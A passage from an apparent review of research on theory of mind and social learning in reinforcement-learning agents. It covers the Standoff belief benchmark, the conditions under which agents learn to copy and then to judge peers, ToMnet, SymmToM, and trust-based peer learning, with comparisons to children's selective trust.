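In another task from the same suite, the agent had to judge a peer's messages by whether they came before or after eye contact. Until the agent made eye contact, the peer named the colour of one of two objects at random, and so was right half of the time. It then named the colour of the correct object, so a single average of its reliability would have been misleading. The agent failed to master this task, although an agent given only the helpful messages solved its version 95.9 per cent of the time.

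### Standoff

Agents in the two apple-and-food tasks only had to judge what the peer could see at the time. In *Standoff* (2024), Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues built a benchmark, based on Penn and Povinelli's three stages, in which what the peer saw earlier also matters. An agent and an opponent face each other across five boxes in a gridworld. A larger and a smaller treat are placed in the boxes one after the other, and may then be moved up to twice. Each treat is briefly visible as it moves. The agent sees everything, including the opaque wall that sometimes blocks the opponent's view.

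Both are then released to choose a box, with curtains hiding their movements from each other. The opponent is closer to the boxes, so it wins if both choose the same one. It follows fixed rules. It goes to the box where it believes the larger treat is. If it doesn't know of a larger treat, it goes to where it believes the smaller one is, and if it knows of neither, it takes the closest box.

The opponent can have a true belief, a false belief or no belief about each treat, which makes nine combinations. If the opponent knows where the larger treat is, the agent should take the smaller one. If the opponent is mistaken about this, it goes to another box and the agent can take the larger treat. If the opponent has never seen the larger treat, the agent's best choice depends on where the opponent goes instead. Ten attributes, such as the number of moves and which of them the opponent sees, generate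 296 orderings of events. Varying the timings, the box positions and whether the opponent is present gives 47,040 trials.

The following trial gives the opponent two false beliefs:

1. The wall is up, and the larger treat goes into box 2.
2. The wall comes down, and the smaller treat goes into box 4.
3. The wall goes up again, and the treats trade places, so the larger is now in box 4 and the smaller in box 2.
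4. The opponent believes that the smaller treat is in box 4 and that there is no other treat, and is wrong on both counts. It goes to box 4 and gets the larger treat by accident.

The agent should therefore take the smaller treat in box 2. An agent that reasoned "the opponent has never seen the larger treat, so that one is safe" would go to box 4 and get nothing. If the wall had been down in the first step, the opponent would have expected the larger treat in box 2 and gone there, leaving the larger treat in box 4 for the agent. The final positions are the same in both cases, but the right choice differs because of one event several steps earlier.

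The table shows the choices that three shortcuts would produce in this trial (the last row) and in four others. "Yield" means taking the smaller treat whenever an opponent is present. "Wall" means taking the larger treat if the wall was up during any event. "Last move" means taking the larger treat unless the opponent saw it enter its current box.

| What the opponent sees | Best choice | Yield | Wall | Last move |
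|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both placements | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller |
| Only the smaller treat's placement | Larger | Smaller (wrong) | Larger | Larger |
| Only the larger treat's placement | Smaller | Smaller | Larger (wrong) | Smaller |
| Both placements, but not a later swap of the two | Larger | Smaller (wrong) | Larger | Larger |
| Only the smaller treat's placement, and not a later swap | Smaller | Smaller | Larger (wrong) | Larger (wrong) |

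"Last move" describes ignorance well, and only the trial with two false beliefs can detect an agent that relies on it. An agent that gets all five trials right could remember where the opponent last saw each treat and avoid the box this record would lead the opponent to. Such an agent would have a second set of treat positions, separate from the true ones, and use it to predict the opponent's mistake. A determined sceptic could still call this a behaviour rule, but the beliefs of an opponent this simple consist of little more than those positions.

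### High scores and poor transfer

Michelson and colleagues used recurrent networks with no component for modelling the opponent. They trained them by supervised learning, although the environment also supports reinforcement learning. Each network watched five frames and chose one of the five boxes, and the training algorithm gave it the correct answer. A reward-trained agent would find out only what was in the box it chose. The results therefore show what such networks can learn from good examples, which isn't necessarily what they would learn from reward.

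The networks reached at least 97 per cent accuracy when trained on the full variety of trials. Some of their weakest results came on trials in which the two treats trade places twice and end up where they began, so an opponent that saw neither swap is right about their locations by luck.

Michelson and colleagues then left most of the belief combinations out of training. One set of networks trained on every trial without an opponent and every trial with a fully informed opponent, much like Stages 1 and 2. These networks did not generalise well to any combination with an uninformed or misinformed opponent. In general, networks trained on one kind of opponent were nearly perfect on other kinds when the same size of treat was best, and did badly otherwise.

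The failure after training with informed opponents is unsurprising, because "yield" was the right answer in every training example with an opponent. The networks had never been trained against an opponent that had missed something, whereas a chimpanzee has had years of experience with such rivals before it is tested. The result shows that this kind of training creates no pressure to track beliefs, but it doesn't show that the networks are incapable of doing so.

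Some networks trained with opponents that were informed about both treats, misinformed about both, or unaware of both. This training covered all three kinds of belief, but the networks still did badly on mixed cases where a different size of treat was best. They seem not to have learned to track the opponent's belief about each treat separately. Michelson and colleagues conclude that the networks learn shallow patterns.

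All networks trained on other combinations did poorly when the opponent didn't know about the larger treat and was wrong about the smaller one, as in the trial above. The opponent finds the larger treat by accident in about 34.5 per cent of these trials, so a network could ignore the opponent, always take the larger treat, and still be right about 65.5 per cent of the time.

Some failures have nothing to do with beliefs. Michelson and colleagues also trained networks on one combination at a time, and classified trials without an opponent by what an opponent would have believed. The best choice in those trials is always the larger treat, yet most networks trained on one such group did badly on the others, so they must have lost track of the treat when events came in an unfamiliar order. An average group has about 2,600 trials, and each network trained on 1.28 million examples, so it repeated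 each trial roughly 490 times and could have memorised a lot. Poor transfer between single groups is therefore weak evidence about theory of mind. The networks trained on every trial without an opponent are a fairer test, because they had seen all the ways treats can move.

### Replacing one part of a working solution

In *Leveraging first-person experience to infer third-person beliefs in a competitive gridworld task* (2025), Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda wrote a program that solves every Standoff trial, then replaced its parts with neural networks to find out which step the networks fail to learn. The program has one chain of modules for the agent and a matching chain for the opponent. Each chain works out which treats are visible and when, forms a belief about where they are, and chooses a box. The agent's choice also depends on the opponent's predicted choice.

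The belief module mostly relies on the latest sighting. It gives a sighting at time step t a weight proportional to e^(2t), so if a treat is seen in box 2 at step 1 and in box 4 at step 3, the later sighting counts e⁴, or about 55, times as much. The opponent's chain counts only the steps at which the wall is down, so the same calculation gives the agent an up-to-date position and the opponent an outdated one, without a special rule for false beliefs.

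A network that replaced a module learned only from whether the agent's final choice was right, while the rest of the program stayed unchanged. The training data began with trials without an opponent, then added trials with informed opponents, and then simple cases of ignorance. The hardest test set contained all the other belief combinations, including every false belief. Michelson and colleagues trained twenty networks in each setting and tested the three that did best on held-out examples of the training data, so the results describe fairly successful runs.

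Networks that detected treats for the agent itself worked almost perfectly on all the tests, regardless of their training data. Networks that had to detect whether the wall blocked the opponent's view did worst, scoring 40 to 52 per cent on the hardest test after training on the simpler data. Random choice would score 20 per cent, and the original program scores 100. The networks that formed the opponent's beliefs transferred to the hardest test only when their training included simple cases of ignorance.

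Detecting a wall is among the easiest tasks in the program, so difficulty is unlikely to explain the failure. With informed opponents, a module that always output "clear view" would lead to the right choice every time, so training would not correct it. When the training data included every kind of trial, nearly all the module networks exceeded 98 per cent. This suggests that, for most parts of the task, the networks could learn the skill but the narrow training did not require it. The result agrees with the argument for emergence, which holds that an agent learns about a peer's hidden trait only if its best action depends on that trait.

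Some failures were unrelated to the opponent. A network that computed the agent's own beliefs reached only 88 per cent, even though trials without an opponent contain the same movements of treats. Michelson and colleagues suggest that networks are hard to train inside a chain of programmed rules. Their networks also had no recurrence, and other designs might transfer better.

### Learning from one's own uncertainty

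People may understand others partly by imagining themselves in the same position, an idea psychologists call simulation theory. Michelson and colleagues tried to give the agent this advantage by using the same network for its own chain and the opponent's. In one version, they trained the network on both chains. In another, they trained it only on the agent's own experience and then applied it to the opponent.

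Shared networks transferred no better than separate ones for detecting treats and forming beliefs, and only marginally better for making decisions. One likely obstacle is that the agent always sees every event in Standoff, so it never has an outdated belief like the opponent's.

The researchers therefore hid random time steps from the agent, raising the share from none to half by the midpoint of training. The agent received five views of each trial, each with different time steps hidden, and another module combined the five resulting beliefs, which could contradict one another. This improved the shared networks that detected treats but did not consistently help the others, and no version handled the hardest trials reliably. Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda (2025), in *A Modular Framework for Analyzing Theory of Mind Learning in Competitive Tasks*, also list swapping roles with the opponent as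 a way to learn from first-person uncertainty.

The idea resembles Heyes's proposed test with ravens, in which the birds would first find out for themselves which screens are transparent. But an agent's experience of not seeing may be of little use unless the agent also learns that the wall stops the opponent from seeing, just as the gaps stopped the agent. Even if a network shares every weight between the two chains, it can still receive the wrong input about what the opponent saw.

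### Relying on a peer that may have missed something

A record of what the peer has seen helps the agent in both competitive feeding and the box task. In competitive feeding, the agent knows where the food is and has to predict what its rival will do. In the box task, it sees where the peer goes and has to work out where the food is.

Suppose the peer always watches the food go into one of two boxes and then walks to the box where it last saw the food. In half of the rounds the peer leaves the room before choosing, and in 80 per cent of those absences someone moves the food to the other box. The peer is right every time it stays but only 20 per cent of the time after it has left, so its overall reliability is 60 per cent. An agent that knows only this average will always follow the peer and find the food equally often. An agent that follows the peer when it has stayed, and otherwise takes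 the other box, finds the food in 90 per cent of rounds (½ × 1 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.9).

This second agent has learned that absence makes the peer unreliable, but it may not have learned why. To find out, an experimenter could let the agent hear the lids whenever someone moves the food, without letting it see which box the food is in. If the agent hears no move while the peer is out, it should follow the peer. If the food moves once, the agent should take the other box. If the food moves twice, it is back where the peer last saw it, so the agent should follow the peer. An agent that works out whether the food is where the peer thinks it is would choose correctly in all three cases, while one that distrusts any peer that has missed something would choose the wrong box in the third.

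None of the experiments above gave a reward-trained agent such a test. The agents in the studies by Labash and colleagues and by Kovač and colleagues learned from reward, but they only had to judge what a peer could currently see. The Standoff networks had to remember what an opponent had missed, but they learned to do so from correct answers. Training an agent by reward on Standoff would close part of this gap, though the size of the rewards would matter. With five boxes, the larger treat in Michelson and colleagues' 2022 design must be worth more than five times the smaller one, because otherwise an agent may do well enough by always going for the smaller treat.

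## Which social behaviours are learned first

Agents generally begin by ignoring their peers, because nothing in an untrained network connects what a peer does with the reward. An agent that always goes for the larger treat in Standoff, for example, behaves as if it had no opponent. In the box task, training could then produce three further behaviours. The agent could copy the peer in every round, copy it only when the peer's record is good, or use that record for new decisions, such as whether to give up some reward to look inside a box. The third behaviour requires a belief about the peer's reliability.

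The order in which an agent learns social behaviours affects how experiments should be interpreted. If training ends while the agent still copies everyone, its lack of beliefs about which peers are reliable is only weak evidence that the network could not have learned them.

### The pull towards copying

The following calculation is only an illustration, for a learner much simpler than a neural network. The learner either guesses, and is right half of the time, or follows the peer. If it follows with probability x, and peers are right with average probability m, its expected reward per round is

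0.5(1 − x) + mx = 0.5 + (m − 0.5)x.

Training usually adjusts x indirectly, through a number θ, where x = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The gradient, the rate at which the reward rises with θ, is x(1 − x)(m − 0.5). A new learner that follows half the time has x = 0.5, so its gradient towards following is 0.25(m − 0.5).

Suppose 80 per cent of peers are right nine times in ten and the rest are right one time in ten. Their average accuracy is m = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so the gradient is 0.06 and the learner starts copying at once. Copying everyone gives an expected reward of 0.74. A learner that judged peers perfectly would copy the reliable ones and guess when paired with the others, for an expected reward of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, so judging can add at most 0.08. If the two kinds of peer are equally common, m is 0.5 and the gradient is zero, so the learner does not start copying, even though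 judging could add 0.20. Both gains would double if the learner could also take the other box when a peer is usually wrong.

Judging starts slowly with either mix because it needs two connections, one from the peer's result to the learner's memory, with strength v, and one from that memory to the choice, with strength w. Suppose the memory holds only the last outcome, so that θ rises by wv after a right choice and falls by wv after a wrong one. For a learner that still follows half of the time, the gradient is 0.08v for w and 0.08w for v, whatever the proportions of the two kinds of peer. If both strengths start at 0.1, each gradient is 0.008, less than a seventh of the gradient towards copying in the first mix. Each connection strengthens faster as the other grows, so judging eventually speeds up, but by then the learner may already be copying everyone.

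Learning to copy also slows down learning to judge. When the learner follows 95 per cent of the time, x(1 − x) drops from 0.25 to about 0.05, and the gradients towards judging shrink to about a fifth of their size. Keßler and colleagues ran into a related problem when they tuned their copying learners to maximise their reward in the ten episodes with the expert. Tuning repeatedly produced low learning rates, which suppressed the learners' own learning and left them performing badly once the expert had gone, so the researchers had to use the solitary learners' rates instead.

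The learner gets no gradient towards using the record for a new decision unless training includes other decisions that depend on the record. The calculation therefore predicts the order "ignore, copy, judge" only when most peers are good. With an equal mix, the learner would have to go straight from ignoring its peers to judging them. The calculation is also not specific to peers, so the learner would be drawn just as strongly to follow a lamp that was right 74 per cent of the time. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (2026) similarly describes social learning in general as ordinary learning that happens in a social setting.

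### Learning beside experts

In 2017, Borsa and colleagues showed that agents rewarded only for reaching a goal could learn to find an expert in a maze and follow it. However, Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2021) point out in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* that those agents did better than solitary ones only when the expert had information hidden from them. Ndousse and colleagues asked whether agents could also learn from experts that were simply more skilled.

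The gridworld contained three identical goal tiles, which the agent had to visit repeatedly in a hidden order. The agent always earned 1 point for the first tile it visited, earned another for each later tile in the right order, and lost 1.5 points for each tile out of order. It could discover the order by trial and error or by watching two experts collecting their own rewards in the same grid.

Agents trained beside the experts on reward alone all learned to visit one tile and then stop, as did agents trained without experts. The calculation that favours copying good experts assumes that the learner already follows half of the time. An untrained agent rarely follows an expert around three tiles by accident, because doing so takes a long series of correct moves. If the probability of following, x, is 0.001, then x(1 − x) is also about 0.001, and the pull towards following almost disappears.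 Meanwhile, the agent learns from the penalties to keep away from the tiles.

Watching the experts doesn't help such an agent either. The training algorithm weights its updates by the reward the agent received, so if an expert does something instructive in an episode where the agent earns nothing, the agent's policy doesn't change. Ndousse and colleagues therefore gave the network a second task, predicting its next observation from the current one and its own action. Failing to anticipate an expert's movements causes prediction errors, and reducing these errors teaches the network to represent the experts even without reward.

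With this prediction loss, most of the five training runs ended with higher scores than the experts, though some failed entirely. The successful agents waited while the experts incurred the penalties of finding the order, and then followed them. A simpler loss, for reproducing the current observation, helped less. Neither loss is specific to peers, since the network also has to predict or reproduce tiles and obstacles, but task reward alone was not enough for agents to learn to follow the experts.

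In one of the successful runs, the agent at first explored mostly for itself and did well when the researchers tested it alone. After about 500,000 episodes it depended on the experts, and it did worse alone because it no longer explored without them. When the researchers then switched it to a mixture of 75 per cent solitary and 25 per cent social episodes, it kept both skills and did even better alone than agents that had always trained alone. Before the switch, copying had replaced independent exploration, which suggests that the 0.5 for guessing in the calculation should be whatever the agent can earn by itself. Agents trained without the penalty for wrong tiles lost less by exploring, and they did not learn to rely on experts.

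Agents trained beside imperfect experts scored higher than solitary agents but lower than agents trained beside near-optimal experts, and they surpassed their experts in only one run in five. The lower scores fit the calculation, since following a worse peer earns less. They don't show whether the agents judged their experts' reliability, because the agents had no better experts to choose.

Agents in this gridworld also changed colour, from red towards blue as they collected rewards and back to red after a mistake. The colour showed a peer's recent success, so an agent could follow only successful peers without remembering anything about them. The researchers also tested trained agents in a new maze with expert guidance and two distractors that moved at random. The agents still did well, but they could have recognised the distractors by their aimless movement.

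### From following to remembering

In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) later built a three-dimensional version of this task with hills and obstacles. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden cyclic order, in either direction, and gained a point for each right sphere and lost one for each wrong sphere. With five spheres, a random order is right one time in twelve. The team trained the agent to follow an expert, a scripted player that knew the order, and then repeat the route after the expert had gone, which they call cultural transmission.

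Bhoopchand and colleagues also prove that some agents can never learn to use an expert. If an agent sees the complete state of the world, learns a separate value for each state, and earns rewards that don't depend on the expert's behaviour, then watching the expert gives it no information beyond what the state already contains. Such an agent ignores the expert at the start of training and still ignores it at the end.

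Their own agent had a recurrent memory and saw only part of the information it needed. During training, the expert sometimes disappeared mid-episode, which the researchers call expert dropout. An "attention loss" trained the network to predict the other player's position relative to the agent. The tasks varied in size, terrain and obstacles, and became harder as the agent improved.

To measure transmission, the researchers compared the agent's score when the expert stayed for the whole episode (A_full), left halfway through (A_half) or never appeared (A_solo). With E as the expert's score, their measure is

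CT = ½ × (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo)/E.

An agent that doesn't use the expert scores about 0. One that follows the expert perfectly but can't do the task alone scores ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.75. One that follows perfectly and remembers the whole route after the expert leaves scores 1.

In a small, flat world with four spheres, training went through four phases. The agent first explored, but its score improved little. It then learned to follow, and CT rose to 0.75. Next, it learned to remember the route, and CT approached 1. In the last phase, CT fell back towards 0 while the agent's score kept rising, because it had learned to find the order of the spheres by trial and error and no longer needed the expert. Agents that had not first learned from an expert did not experiment in this way.

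The researchers wanted an agent that kept learning from others, so they prevented the last phase by making the tasks harder whenever CT was high. In the longest experiment, social learning emerged within about 100 hours in small, simple worlds, and the tasks then became harder over another 200 hours. The researchers also trained versions that each lacked one component, repeating the training ten times for each version.

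| Missing ingredient | Result |
|---|---|
| Expert | Scored about zero and learned to avoid the spheres |
| Memory | Scored about zero and could not retain a route |
| Attention loss | Scored about zero and treated the expert as background |
| Expert dropout | Learned faster at first, but could not continue alone |
| Gradual increase in difficulty (tasks drawn from the full range throughout) | Reached about half the CT of the complete agent |
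| Easier tasks (highest difficulty throughout) | Hardly learned |

The agent received no reward for imitating, but its social learning did not emerge from task reward alone, because the attention loss also gave it a training signal about the peer. *Learning Few-Shot Imitation as Cultural Transmission*, the later journal version, reports a few neurons that encode whether the expert is present. Agents trained without the attention loss had no such neurons. In this task, the network apparently needed the attention loss to detect the expert before it could learn from reward to follow.

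None of the four phases involves learning to judge the expert. The experts in training were nearly perfect, so m was close to 1 and judging them would have helped very little, and the finished agent followed wrong demonstrations as well as right ones. Random errors did less harm, as the agent could still work out and remember the route when up to 30 per cent of the expert's movements were random, although it had never encountered such an expert in training. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest that training with a variety of experts, some of them noisy or pursuing other goals, would teach an agent to choose whom to learn from.

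### Copying the majority, then the best

*Social learning spontaneously emerges by searching optimal heuristics with deep reinforcement learning* (Ha and Jeong, 2023) reports the clearest sequence from copying to selective copying. In its simulations, 100 agents searched for good solutions to a puzzle. A solution was a string of 15 ones and zeros, and its payoff depended on how the digits combined, so changing one digit could make a good solution much worse. At each of 200 steps, an agent saw the solutions and payoffs of three others, chosen at random, and produced a new solution. All the agents used the same neural network, but each received the payoff of its own solution as its reward.

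Ha and Jeong saved the network at several points in training and tested each saved version on fixed cases. In one case, two neighbours shared a poor solution and a third had a better one, which distinguishes copying the majority from copying the best solution.

1. After 1,000 rounds of training, the network produced nearly random solutions and ignored the neighbours.
2. From about 1,500 rounds, it copied the most common solution.
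3. From about 2,500 rounds, it copied the best solution.
4. After 3,000 rounds, it began to compare the best neighbour's payoff with its own. It copied that neighbour only if the neighbour was doing better, and otherwise searched at random.

The trained network's payoff averaged 83.0, compared with 77.5 for the best of twelve hand-written strategies. Random search rarely helps the agent that does it, but it gives the others new solutions to copy, so Ha and Jeong interpret the last stage as long-term cooperation. When they changed who could see whom, how rugged the puzzle was or how often it changed, the network still ended with a similar strategy, but sometimes spent longer at an intermediate stage.

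The inputs partly explain this order. The network received the precomputed frequency and rank of each solution as unlabelled numbers. It learned more slowly without the frequencies and took far longer to reach the final strategy without the ranks. Majority copying was a mediocre strategy, but it probably came first because it relied on a simple input and was therefore easy to learn. Each round of training used a new puzzle. When the researchers instead used only one or ten fixed puzzles, the network settled on a single solution, so learning from neighbours was unnecessary.

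The result supports the prediction that undiscriminating copying comes before selective copying. But the agents selected solutions by their visible payoffs, which is much easier than judging peers by their records. A neighbour's past errors would not matter if its current solution had the highest payoff. The network also had no memory, so it could not have tracked its neighbours' records.

### How many good peers it takes

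Few studies from 2025 or 2026 examine the learning order directly. The closest is *Social-spatial dependencies for learning visual navigation*, in which Govoni and Romanczuk (2026) varied the number of skilled peers. An agent had to find an invisible patch in a square arena by using the walls as landmarks or following others. It shared the arena with up to five peers, some of which walked straight to the patch while the rest wandered at random. They trained 40 agents for each combination of peers, using an evolutionary algorithm instead of reinforcement learning.

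They then compared how quickly each agent reached the patch alone and with another agent already there. The typical agent came to depend on others if its training included at least two skilled peers. Additional skilled peers did not increase this dependence, and the number of random wanderers did not change the threshold.

The calculation above would not have predicted this, because it uses only the average quality of the peers. With two skilled peers and three wanderers, an agent that picked a peer at random would usually follow a wanderer. But the agents could see whether a peer was on the patch or still exploring, and many that trained with both kinds waited until somebody had reached the patch before following. An agent that can pick out good peers by a visible sign doesn't need the average peer to be good. The equivalent in the box task would be learning to follow a costume, and the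 equal mix would then offer an easy first step after all.

With three or more skilled peers, fewer agents were pure followers, and more used a mixed strategy, navigating by the walls at first and by their peers near the patch. Skilled peers tended to arrive first and block the way, so following them closely had a drawback. About a third of the agents still navigated independently.

Govoni and Romanczuk compared agents only after training, so their study shows what agents learn from different groups of peers but not in what order. A more direct experiment would train agents on the box task with no visible sign of which peers are good, save copies at regular intervals, and test each copy on the same set of peer records. With 80, 65 and 50 per cent good peers, the initial gradients towards copying would be 0.06, 0.03 and 0. If the calculation is roughly right, agents should learn to copy early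 in the first case and later in the second, and copying should not be the first thing they learn in the third.

The same experiment could test a curriculum, a planned order of training tasks. Training with mostly good peers at first might teach the agent to notice what peers do, and a later equal mix of good and bad peers would make judging them worthwhile. But the first stage could also entrench a habit of copying peers, much as training against fully informed opponents taught the Standoff networks a rule that failed with mistaken opponents.

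### The order in children

Children develop social understanding in a fairly regular order. In 2004, Wellman and Liu published a scale based on tests of 75 children aged from nearly three to six and a half. Most children who passed a later task had also passed the earlier ones. They typically understood first that people can want different things, then that people can believe different things, and then that someone who hasn't looked inside a box doesn't know what it contains. After that, they understood that people can hold false beliefs, and finally that people can hide what they feel.

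The scale measures what children understand about minds, not whom they copy. Experiments on selective trust are closer to the box task. Koenig and Harris (2005) showed children two people naming familiar objects, one correctly and the other incorrectly. The two then gave conflicting names for an object the child had never seen. Four-year-olds predicted that the accurate speaker would be right again, preferred to ask her, and accepted her name for the object. Three-year-olds did none of these reliably, though they did trust a knowledgeable speaker over an ignorant one.

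In a 2007 follow-up, Pasquini, Corriveau, Koenig and Harris varied how often each speaker was right. Three-year-olds preferred the more accurate speaker only if she had made no mistakes. Four-year-olds also preferred a speaker who was right 75 per cent of the time to one who was right 25 per cent of the time. The younger children seemed to distrust anyone who had made a single error, while the older ones compared how often each speaker was wrong, so the cruder rule again came first.

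The rest of the comparison between children and agents is weaker. The three-year-olds already discounted ignorant speakers, so these experiments don't show an early stage of copying everybody. Four-year-olds used a speaker's record to make predictions about the speaker, choose whom to ask and decide whose answers to accept. They had had years of practice at all three, whereas an agent trained only to accept or reject advice wouldn't be rewarded for learning the first two. The studies compared children of different ages, who also differ in language and memory, while the stages in an agent come from continued training on one task.

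Experience may affect the order in children too. Wellman and colleagues reported in 2006 that children in Beijing usually understood that someone can be ignorant of a fact before they understood that people can hold different beliefs, the reverse of the order in the original study. If upbringing can change the order, children have no fixed order that learning agents should follow.

The training methods more closely resemble the help that adults give children. Kovač and colleagues describe the psychologist Jerome Bruner's idea of scaffolding, in which a caretaker helps less and demands more as a child becomes more capable. Expert dropout and increasingly difficult tasks do something similar for an agent. Bhoopchand and colleagues draw such parallels themselves, but they don't present their method as a direct model of child development.

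## Agents built with a model of their peers

Bhoopchand and colleagues' agents learned to follow an expert only after the designers added a training signal about the expert's position. Designers who want an agent to judge its peers could go further and give it an explicit peer model, a module or training signal that makes the agent predict or rate the others.

One reason to build a peer model into an agent is that training on reward alone produces an estimate of reliability only if several conditions hold together, and even then it may produce a simpler rule, such as the last-outcome rule. In the box task, a programmer could write the ideal tally in one line, and the agent would have it from its first episode. An engineer could read the tally and correct it, whereas a recurrent network may spread the same information over its whole hidden state. A peer model can also learn from every move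 a peer makes, while task reward may arrive once per episode and is often the same whether or not the agent judged its peer correctly. The Overcooked agents of Mon-Williams and colleagues had no built-in peer model, which is partly why it is hard to tell whether they learned about their partners or about the switch.

### Predicting what another agent will do

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, built the best-known early peer model, ToMnet. It watches agents in a gridworld and predicts what they will do next. It has three parts, which learn together:

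- The character network reads recordings of an agent's past episodes and condenses them into a short list of numbers that describes its lasting traits.
- The mental-state network reads the current episode so far, together with that description, and produces a second list for the agent's present state of mind.
- The prediction network combines both lists with the current scene to predict the agent's next move, which objects it will take and where it will go.

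The first two parts match the distinction between a peer's lasting skill and its changing knowledge.

Rabinowitz and colleagues tested ToMnet on a gridworld version of the Sally–Anne test. The agents it observed could see only a five-by-five window of squares. Each preferred one of four objects but had to reach a star first. In the test, an agent saw its preferred object, walked away to the star, and then normally turned back. Sometimes the objects swapped places when the agent reached the star. Agents became much less likely to turn back if they could see the swap, but behaved as though nothing had changed if it happened out of view.

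ToMnet was given the whole grid, including every swap, and still predicted that an agent that had missed a swap would go back to the old location. However, it wrongly predicted that swaps too distant for the agent to see would have some effect on its behaviour. Its predictions were much the same when it was trained without any swaps, so it had not simply memorised how agents react to them. When the agents had different fields of view, ToMnet also estimated from their past behaviour roughly how far each could see, and therefore which were most likely to be mistaken.

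However, ToMnet only observed the agents. It never had to act on its predictions, and nothing the agents did affected it. It could state an agent's beliefs explicitly only after Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the observed agents to report where they thought each object was, then trained ToMnet to predict these reports. Rabinowitz and colleagues point out that real peers rarely provide such labels.

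### Keeping track of what others know

Sclar, Neubig and Bisk (2022), in *Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind*, gave a model of their peers to agents that had to act. In their environment, SymmToM, three or four agents move around a grid, each starting with a few pieces of information. Each turn, an agent can speak one piece, which only agents on neighbouring squares hear. Agents earn reward for hearing something new and for telling others something new. An agent that has collected every piece can also return to its base for a large reward, but it then forgets everything it learned from others. Agents can see who is near whom but can't overhear distant conversations, so they have to work out who probably knows what.

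Sclar and colleagues gave each agent a table showing which pieces of information it thought each agent knew. Fixed rules filled in most of it. For example, when an agent heard someone share a piece, it marked that piece as known to everyone near the speaker. For conversations out of earshot, they tried assuming nothing was said, assuming each speaker chose the piece most useful to its listeners, and training a small network to estimate what was said.

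The best of these agents earned 42 per cent more on average than agents with an ordinary recurrent memory. The version that learned to estimate unheard conversations was no better than the fixed rules and sometimes much worse, which favours building the model by hand. Agents that received the true table did better still.

Neither comparison precisely measures the value of modelling others, because the table also told each agent what it knew itself. The recurrent agents had to remember this unaided, and they visited their bases too early more often. The remaining shortfall was partly due to planning. When there were more pieces of information than agents, a hand-written strategy of meeting in the middle and reciting everything earned 92 per cent more than even the agents with the true table. In separate tests, the agents also generally failed to infer what two distant agents had told each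 other.

Another approach is to reward an agent directly for understanding its peers. Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to state their own beliefs about the task and to predict the beliefs of others. A prediction of this kind is a second-order belief, a belief about a belief. The reward became

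r = r(task) + λ × r(prediction),

where r(prediction) is higher the smaller the agent's errors about the others' beliefs, and λ sets how much this matters.

Two cooperating agents and an adversary moved between two landmarks, one of which was the target. The cooperating agents could sense how close they were to the target, but the adversary had to infer it from their movements. When only the cooperating agents received the prediction reward, their score rose from 2.21 to 2.76 and the adversary's fell from −15.2 to −17.8. When only the adversary received it, its score rose to −14.0 and theirs fell to 1.64. The extra reward therefore helped whichever side received it.

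Oguntola and colleagues call these results preliminary because they come from five training runs in one simple environment. The method also needs access to every agent's beliefs during training. An agent can increase its prediction reward by seeking situations where its peers' beliefs are easy to predict. The researchers intended this, hoping that agents would learn to observe and communicate, but the easiest beliefs to predict may not be the ones that matter for the task.

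### Learning which advisers to trust

ToMnet and SymmToM model what peers will do or what they know. The agents in *Peer Learning* (Derstroff, Cerrato and colleagues, 2023) are built to estimate how reliable their peers are. Several agents learn the same task from scratch, each in its own copy of the environment. At each step, an agent describes its situation to the others, asks what they would do, and chooses among their suggestions and its own.

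The agent keeps a trust value v for each adviser, including itself, and follows adviser j with probability

e^(v(j)/τ) / Σ e^(v(k)/τ),

where the sum runs over all the advisers. The temperature τ determines how strongly trust affects the choice. Suppose two advisers have trust values of 0.8 and 0.3. At τ = 1, the agent follows the better one 62 per cent of the time, and at τ = 0.1 more than 99 per cent of the time. A temperature that falls during training makes the agent try everybody at first, to gather evidence about them, and rely on its favourites later.

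After following a suggestion, the agent updates its trust in whoever made it:

v ← (1 − α)v + α(r + γQ).

Here r is the immediate reward, Q is the agent's own estimate of the reward it can expect from its new situation, and γ is the discount factor. The agent needs Q because good advice often leads to reward only later.

This update can credit an adviser for the agent's own good position. Suppose the agent is next to the goal, where it already expects a reward of 0.9, and consults an adviser whose advice leaves that expectation unchanged. When it is far from the goal, it consults another adviser, whose advice raises its expectation from 0.3 to 0.4. Ignoring discounting, the first adviser scores 0.9 and the second 0.4, although only the second helped. Derstroff and colleagues therefore tested a version that subtracts the reward the agent would expect if it chose its own action, which gives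 scores of 0 and 0.1.

One test of the system included a dishonest adviser in a gridworld where agents earned reward only at a goal. The adviser always recommended moving away from the goal. Every step short of the goal earned zero, so bad advice didn't reduce immediate reward, and the agents had to use their estimates of future reward to detect it. They learned to ignore the adviser and still did better than an agent training alone.

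In another group, two learners could consult an expert and a novice, neither of which was still learning. The learners soon rated the novice's advice as poor. They followed the expert at first, but relied on it less once another agent had overtaken it. A belief about reliability should change in this way, and a fixed label such as "expert" would make that hard.

The trust values mattered less when every adviser was an honest fellow learner. On four simulated robots that had to learn to move, agents that chose among suggestions at random averaged a normalised score of 65.0, compared with 59.7 for agents training alone. Agents that used trust values scored 66.4, or 62.6 with the correction for their own expectations. In the larger of two gridworlds, random choice beat the full system by 69 to 58. Most of the benefit in these tasks probably came from trying other learners' ideas, which can help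 even if those learners are weak. Judging their reliability adds little when they are all about equally good, as one would also expect from the argument for emergence.

In their main experiments, Derstroff and colleagues also combined the trust values with two other mechanisms. One evaluated each suggestion regardless of who made it, and the other pooled all the agents' experiences into a shared ranking of advisers. The success against the adversary therefore can't be credited to individual trust alone. They also set α to 0.99. In the formula as written, this replaces 99 per cent of the old trust value at each update, so the result is closer to the last-outcome rule than to a tally. The agent also judges advice by its own estimates of future reward, which are poor early in training. An agent that judges peers by how often they agree with it has the same problem.

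### Trust in a situation

Chen, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *In Trust We Survive*, present a method called Emergent Trust Learning, which adds a trust value to an ordinary reward learner. The value lies between −1 and 1 and changes at each step by

αs − βd + γ(T̄ − T).

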